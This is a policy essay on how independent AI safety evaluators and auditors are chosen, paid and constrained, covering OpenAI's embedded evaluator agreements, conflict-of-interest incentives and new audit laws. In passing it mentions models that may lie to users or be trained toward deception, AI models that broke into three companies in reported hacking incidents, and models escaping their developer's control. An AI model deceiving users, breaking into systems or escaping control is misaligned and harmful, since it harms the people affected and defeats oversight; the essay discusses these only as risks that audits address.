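Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI "final say on much of what is being investigated". The magazine disclosed in the article that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI does have final say over some decisions. It sets the limits of each assessment, and in many cases it approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams.

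OpenAI doesn't have a veto over Apollo's conclusions, at least under the terms Apollo has described. Apollo could publish a finding that training had rewarded deception, add that OpenAI had redacted the main evidence, and tell readers how much they could still rely on the finding. That would embarrass OpenAI, but it couldn't block publication on the grounds that the finding was unfavourable.

The promise not to hide unfavourable findings may be hard to enforce, though. Nearly everything about how a company trains its best model is commercially sensitive, so OpenAI could usually find a plausible reason to redact a page it disliked. Apollo can describe how redactions damaged its report, but the public terms don't mention any outsider who could decide whether OpenAI's reason was genuine. METR, Transluce and Goodfire may not have the same protections, since OpenAI made different arrangements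 with each.

OpenAI had set out its general approach in September. It wanted assessors to challenge its assumptions and check whether teams had kept to the conditions of their own safety arguments (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions. Allowing time for repairs makes sense if an evaluator has found a way past a safeguard, because publishing it at once would help attackers, but it makes less sense if the evaluator has found that a model lies to its users, who could protect themselves if they knew.

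Many researchers had expected more. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the agreements gave the assessors very narrow access, NPR reported. She said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Conversations with staff, she said, "help you find your blind spots."

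OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more people and seek formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

This reply is reasonable as a defence of a pilot, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Employees probably can't open every file either, so "employee-like" never meant unlimited, but an employee can ask a colleague a question without getting the colleague onto an approved list. METR had written in October that outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less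 expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible evaluators but thought the agreements clearly fell short of Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its voluntary accord with the White House and didn't mention Altman's commitment. He hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access.

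It isn't yet clear whether Anthropic gives evaluators more freedom than OpenAI does. Critics could list the gaps in OpenAI's terms because Apollo had published many of those terms, while Anthropic had described its arrangement with Accenture mostly in general language. Anthropic will have kept its promise better than OpenAI has if Accenture's evaluators can read internal messages and publish what employees tell them, but not if they too have a list of approved contacts.

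### Three dismissals

Shortly before it signed these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and a colleague named Wang. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Korbak and Balesni said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

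OpenAI disputed this, saying it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. The later agreements support that statement, but they don't show why the three lost their jobs, because a company can want evaluators on the premises and still punish employees for talking to them without permission.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose an employee sends an evaluator a confidential log showing that a safeguard failed. He has mishandled sensitive information and told her something she needed to know. Whether dismissing him was fair would depend on what else was in the log, whether he had an approved way to raise the problem, and how the company had treated other people who broke the same rule. Apparently neither side has published the messages in the actual case, so outsiders can't tell what the three shared, with whom, or whether anyone had warned them.

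Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to the dismissed staff and outsiders. This account is secondhand, and he had just lost his job. But employees can be frightened by the case without knowing the facts. If they aren't sure what they are allowed to say, the safest course is to talk to an evaluator only when a manager has told them to.

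Apollo must involve OpenAI when an unlisted employee approaches it, which may add to this problem. The requirement might not discourage someone who wants to explain how a training run works, but it would discourage someone who thinks her manager is ignoring a danger. Without hearing from such employees, evaluators could have all the code they asked for and still not know where to look.

### Dependence without a fee

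NPR interviewed outside evaluators in September and found that they have much less power than the companies they evaluate and may have conflicts of interest. An evaluator with its own money still needs a developer's permission to study unreleased models. Even if METR refused all payment from OpenAI, it would need an invitation to examine OpenAI's largest training run.

The prospect of being invited back can affect what an evaluator writes. Suppose that a mild report gives an evaluator a 90% chance of getting another assessment, and a harsh one only 60%. If all its later reports are mild, it can expect an average of nine more assessments after a mild report now and six after a harsh one, so the harsh report loses it three. The evaluator has this incentive to be mild if it suspects the developer would hold a grudge, even if the developer has made no threats and doesn't intend to retaliate.

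An evaluator who cares about safety may find the pressure to soften her findings to keep her access harder to resist than a bribe. She can tell herself that doing three more assessments will protect more people than writing one blunt paragraph, and she may be right. Bandura called this reasoning moral justification. If she reasons this way every time, she will keep her access for years without ever reporting anything unwelcome.

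The developer also benefits from the relationship. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that one aim of inviting outside experts was to foster trust in its evaluations and safeguards. A well-known evaluator could therefore bargain over terms, because its refusal to take part would embarrass the developer. A small, little-known group would have much less influence, particularly if another group would accept worse terms.

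Evaluators can also depend on a developer for computing power, though this dependence is less obvious. Testing a large model thousands of times is expensive, and OpenAI is to supply the computing power that Apollo needs for its independent tests. An evaluator who makes fewer attempts is more likely to miss a rare fault, so a developer that provided little computing power, perhaps only to save money, would make a clean result more likely without interfering in the test.

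Evaluators may also have a personal stake in the companies they examine. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, pointed out that some evaluators come from AI companies and still own shares they can't yet sell. An evaluator with $2 million in a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if her report cut the company's value by 5%. Others may hope to work for the developer later. Koivula and Tlaie compared them to regulators who move to the firms they once oversaw.

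A developer can also try to buy an evaluator. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal is good evidence that Goodfire's leaders value something besides money. But they and any staff who own shares now know roughly what the company could be worth to OpenAI.

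Evaluators could disclose interests like these, or agree to a fixed cooling-off period during which they wouldn't take a job with a developer they had assessed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a rule requiring its embedded evaluators to do either. When an evaluator reports no serious problem with a model, readers may therefore not know whether the person who wrote the report owned shares in the developer or had applied for a job there.

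## Proposals for making auditors independent

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer can lose money by criticising it, and so can an auditor who owns none but wants to keep the developer as a client. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million a year and will need audits for four more years. If refusing to pass an unsafe model carries a 50% chance of losing the client, a refusal costs the auditor $2 million in fees on average, while passing the model costs it nothing unless somebody finds out.

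An auditor can expect to profit from a false pass when *F* × *n* × *r* is greater than *d* × *P*, where *F* is the yearly fee, *n* is the number of years left, *r* is the chance that a refusal loses the client, *d* is the chance that someone detects the false pass, and *P* is the penalty. If *F* × *n* × *r* is $2 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty would have to reach $20 million to cancel the gain.

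Real penalties can be much smaller. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, the SEC, which regulates American financial markets, accused its auditor Prager Metis of failing to understand the risk in FTX's ties to a hedge fund that FTX's chief executive controlled. Prager agreed to pay $745,000 without admitting or denying the findings. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is only $74,500, compared with the $2 million, and the full penalty would be too small even if detection were certain. Thomson Reuters' *Prager Metis Settles SEC Charges for Faulty FTX Audits* reports that the firm paid another $1,205,000 for separate violations of independence rules, which brings the total to $1.95 million. The SEC also restricted the new audit clients Prager could accept, which may have cost the firm more than either payment. However, the SEC accused Prager of negligence, so the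 firm may never have considered giving a false pass.

The condition ignores professional pride, which would lead many auditors to refuse to sign a false report however much they were paid. It also ignores reputation, which can reward leniency as well as punish it, and assumes that the auditor knows the pass is false. A larger penalty wouldn't help with an auditor who sincerely believes his biased conclusion, but taking the choice of auditor away from the developer might.

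The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Average cost of refusing | Penalty needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $20 million |
| The auditor must leave after one more year | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Checks raise the chance of detection to 50% | $2 million | $4 million |
| Someone else picks the auditor, and the chance of losing the client falls to 5% | $0.2 million | $2 million |

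### Licensed verifiers

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a scheme in which governments set safety goals and license private organisations to hold developers to them. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a version in which developers volunteer for certification and get partial protection from lawsuits. These organisations can lose their licences if their clients don't meet the government's goals.

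A verifier with ten clients like the one in the example would lose $40 million in future fees if it lost its licence. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is $4 million, twice the cost of a refusal. But if the government withdrew the licence in only a quarter of the cases it detected, the expected loss would fall to $1 million and a false pass would be profitable again.

Governments may well hesitate to impose penalties that would put a large auditor out of business. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that they have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. His main example of audits giving false assurance is the credit rating agencies before 2008, which had government certification, as AI verifiers would. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could take its loans to a more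 accommodating one, and the agencies were penalized only about a decade later. He expects AI verifiers to check the legal minimum and compete on speed and cost.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around for a verifier, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. This part of his objection seems weaker, because a regulator could give more assignments to verifiers whose results hold up when another team repeats the tests. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy, and for the regulator's approval instead of the developer's.

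In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) use the summer's hacking incidents to argue for licensing. They say the public knows about the incidents only because the companies disclosed them. (Freedman runs Fathom.) That claim is too strong for OpenAI's attack, since Freedman and Hadfield acknowledge that Hugging Face's own security team had noticed it. It fits Anthropic better, because its models had broken into three companies months before anyone realised. However, Anthropic itself had missed those break-ins, so a verifier would have needed regular access to its logs, not just a yearly visit, to find them.

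### Insurers with their own money at stake

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to verifiers that developers choose and pay, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that wrongly judges a model safe may have to pay for the damage, so it has reason to want an honest inspection, whoever carries it out.

The Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs her house also protects the neighbours, but she gets nothing for that, so she may spend too little. A company that insures the whole street gains from every house that doesn't burn, so it has more reason to pay for prevention. Trout (2024) suggested a government-run version for AI, in which developers would pay a risk-based fee for each large training run. He recommended basing the fee on effective compute, which is roughly computation adjusted for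 better methods. If the fee depended on nothing else, a careless developer would pay the same as a careful one that used the same effective compute.

An insurer also cares only about the losses it has to cover. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and the policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, but the insurer's expected loss is $1 million, so it wouldn't spend more than that on preventing the disaster. A government could require more coverage, but insurers might not sell it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

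The record of cyber insurance is discouraging too. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' precautions. Insurers learned to price bad security but didn't improve it. CSIS is mostly concerned with the many businesses that use AI, whose insurers can't see which models they run. An insurer covering five frontier developers could demand much closer inspection, though a single catastrophe might bankrupt it.

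### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI developers no longer choose their assessors or pay them directly. Each leading AI company would instead contribute to a fund, perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote in 2025, this was $10 million to $50 million per company, close to what large American companies paid their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. Assessors would switch to assessing a different company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

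A fund like this makes *r* small, because an angry developer can't dismiss the assessor. The developer could still threaten to stop contributing. If five companies each paid in $20 million and one left, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, and its managers might start choosing assessors no developer would object to. A law making contributions compulsory would remove this threat. Illinois already allows a state agency to charge large developers for the cost of administering its AI safety law, although the state doesn't use the money to hire auditors.

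The fund would have to pay for computing as well as salaries. METR took no fee for investigating OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, but it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. It spent them on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. With its own budget, METR could have considered another company's model, though OpenAI would have had to agree to let a rival's system read its confidential logs.

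### How much the auditor saw

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four assurance levels, so that readers can tell a brief look from a thorough investigation. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, requires auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on what the company says, and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

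Publishing the level of assurance would help with a problem that Buck, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes. If an assessor with little access gives its best guess, a developer with something to hide benefits from hiding it. The assessor can mark the developer down for secrecy instead, but then its ratings are inaccurate. One rating project marked Google down this way on security, and some Google DeepMind staff found the project less credible as a result. An assessor with a scale of assurance could publish its honest guess and state separately that the guess is based on very little information. Customers who look only at the guess would still be misled.

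Brundage and colleagues also make financial proposals, since labels don't change the auditor's incentives. They would make auditors disclose financial ties, standardise contract terms so that developers couldn't shop for favourable ones, and require a cooling-off period for people moving either way between auditors and developers. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want a nonprofit body to check auditors and withdraw accreditation from those that do poor work, like the board that inspects American accounting firms. This oversight body would do the most to raise *d*. Many of the contributors work for organisations that might sell such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have relevant experience but also stand to gain from the proposals.

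### What the law requires

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, though the developer can require the auditor to read it on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The lead auditor signs a report that explains any material failure to comply, and the developer publishes it, with redactions, within 30 days.

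The audit covers compliance with the law, including whether the developer followed its own safety framework. As with Anthropic's yearly review, a company could pass while releasing a dangerous model. A bad report doesn't stop a release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. These penalties fall on the developer, so they add nothing to *P* for an auditor who signs a false report.

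Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement begins. A trial would help an honest company fix its mistakes early. It would also let a company learn how strict an auditor is before it has to publish the auditor's findings.

California approved SB 813 on 9 September. The law requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating expert verifiers, and to write procedures for suspending those with conflicts of interest or poor standards (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Verifiers may charge the company they assess a market-rate fee, but the fee can't depend on the result. The law doesn't require developers to hire a verifier, or to publish or act on a bad report. An early version would have protected certified developers from lawsuits. The final version lets a court treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive.

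The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with California's AI rules. Auditors can't check their own work or have interests likely to impair their independence, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as such an interest (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

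An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final text forbids them only to seek or accept such a job during the audit, so an auditor in California can give a developer a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. The final text kept a 12-month wait for people who move from a responsible job at the developer to auditing the same work.

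The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models. The developer appoints the evaluators, and can go without them if it searches and finds nobody qualified or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The EU has more power than Illinois to act on problems with a model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

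The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make the very largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. According to BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no progress since the bill's referral to committees on 23 July, and MLex (2026) called federal AI legislation stalled. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

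The bill would also override state laws that impose new auditing duties on developers, which could leave some companies with less oversight. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the threshold for the largest developers at $5 billion in revenue over three years, along with $10 billion in AI spending. A company that earns $1 billion a year needs an audit in Illinois but would fall below the federal threshold.

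Six technology companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable, so each company would presumably choose and pay its own auditor and could ignore a bad report.

| Measure | Who picks and pays the auditor | After a bad report |
|---|---|---|
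| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Publication with redactions; possible civil penalties |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | No set consequence |
| California AB 1405 | Usually the developer | The auditor gives the report to its client |
| EU code of practice | The developer | The Commission can fine it or restrict the model under the AI Act |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | The developer | Federal overseers hear of it; emergency orders are possible |
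| White House accord | Apparently the developer | Nothing enforceable |

The developer picks the auditor in every row of the table. Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result, but the developer in the opening example already pays $1 million a year whatever the auditor finds. The auditor still has $2 million at stake because the developer can choose someone else next year.

None of these measures adopts the package with the best field evidence, the Gujarat reforms, which cut false reports by about 80%. A common fund with random assignment and repeat tests would come closest. Licences and compulsory rotation hadn't kept Gujarat's auditors honest before the trial, so California's register or a rotation rule may not be enough. Nobody has yet tried compulsory insurance, a common fund or the higher assurance levels on frontier AI developers.

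### Reviewers inside the company

Internal reviewers can also have a financial reason to approve a launch. A reviewer who would lose $3 million in shares by leaving, and who thinks opposing a launch carries a 10% chance of losing her job, can expect an honest objection to cost her $300,000 on average. She may face no penalty for approving an unsafe model, since the executives made the decision. A developer could reduce her expected loss by promising that anyone it dismisses within a year of a written objection will keep their shares.

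Such a promise works only if the objection is in writing. A written objection could also reach the people who make the final decision. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers' dissent never reached the senior officials who gave the final approval. Reviewers could each write down a recommendation, and what would change it, before they meet and hear what their managers think. The file would then go unedited to the executive who decides and to the board. Reviewers may object to everything to protect themselves, and an executive won't learn much from routine objections, so the form should require each reviewer to choose between release and delay.

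Naming who decides makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else was responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic already say which executives approve a release, but researchers found no named person at either company with responsibility for withdrawing a model. The document that names who approves a release could also name who is responsible for withdrawing it. Illinois will require outside auditors to assess whether developers have designated senior staff to carry out the law's requirements and given them enough power to do so. Naming one person can also let the others relax, so each reviewer could sign for the tests she checked. The experiment on programmers and bias gives this some support, though it measured only intentions.

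California's AB 1405 makes outside auditors list anything within the scope of an audit that they didn't assess, and any serious gaps in the evidence. Developers could require the same of their own reviewers, along with the reason for each omission and the name of the person who decided on it. Dora, the invented reviewer who cancelled a test because she expected it to fail, would have to give a false reason in writing or admit the real one. Farah, who approved a launch halfway through a four-day test, would have to record that only two days of it had been completed.

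The list would help Emil, who never thought of testing for network attacks, only if someone else had written the headings. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk would be a reasonable starting point for them. It covers expert help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. Under each heading, a reviewer would either cite a test or explain why there wasn't one.

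Company lawyers may dislike such a list because anyone who later sued would ask for it first. But without the list, a careful reviewer who asked for another week and was refused might be unable to prove that.
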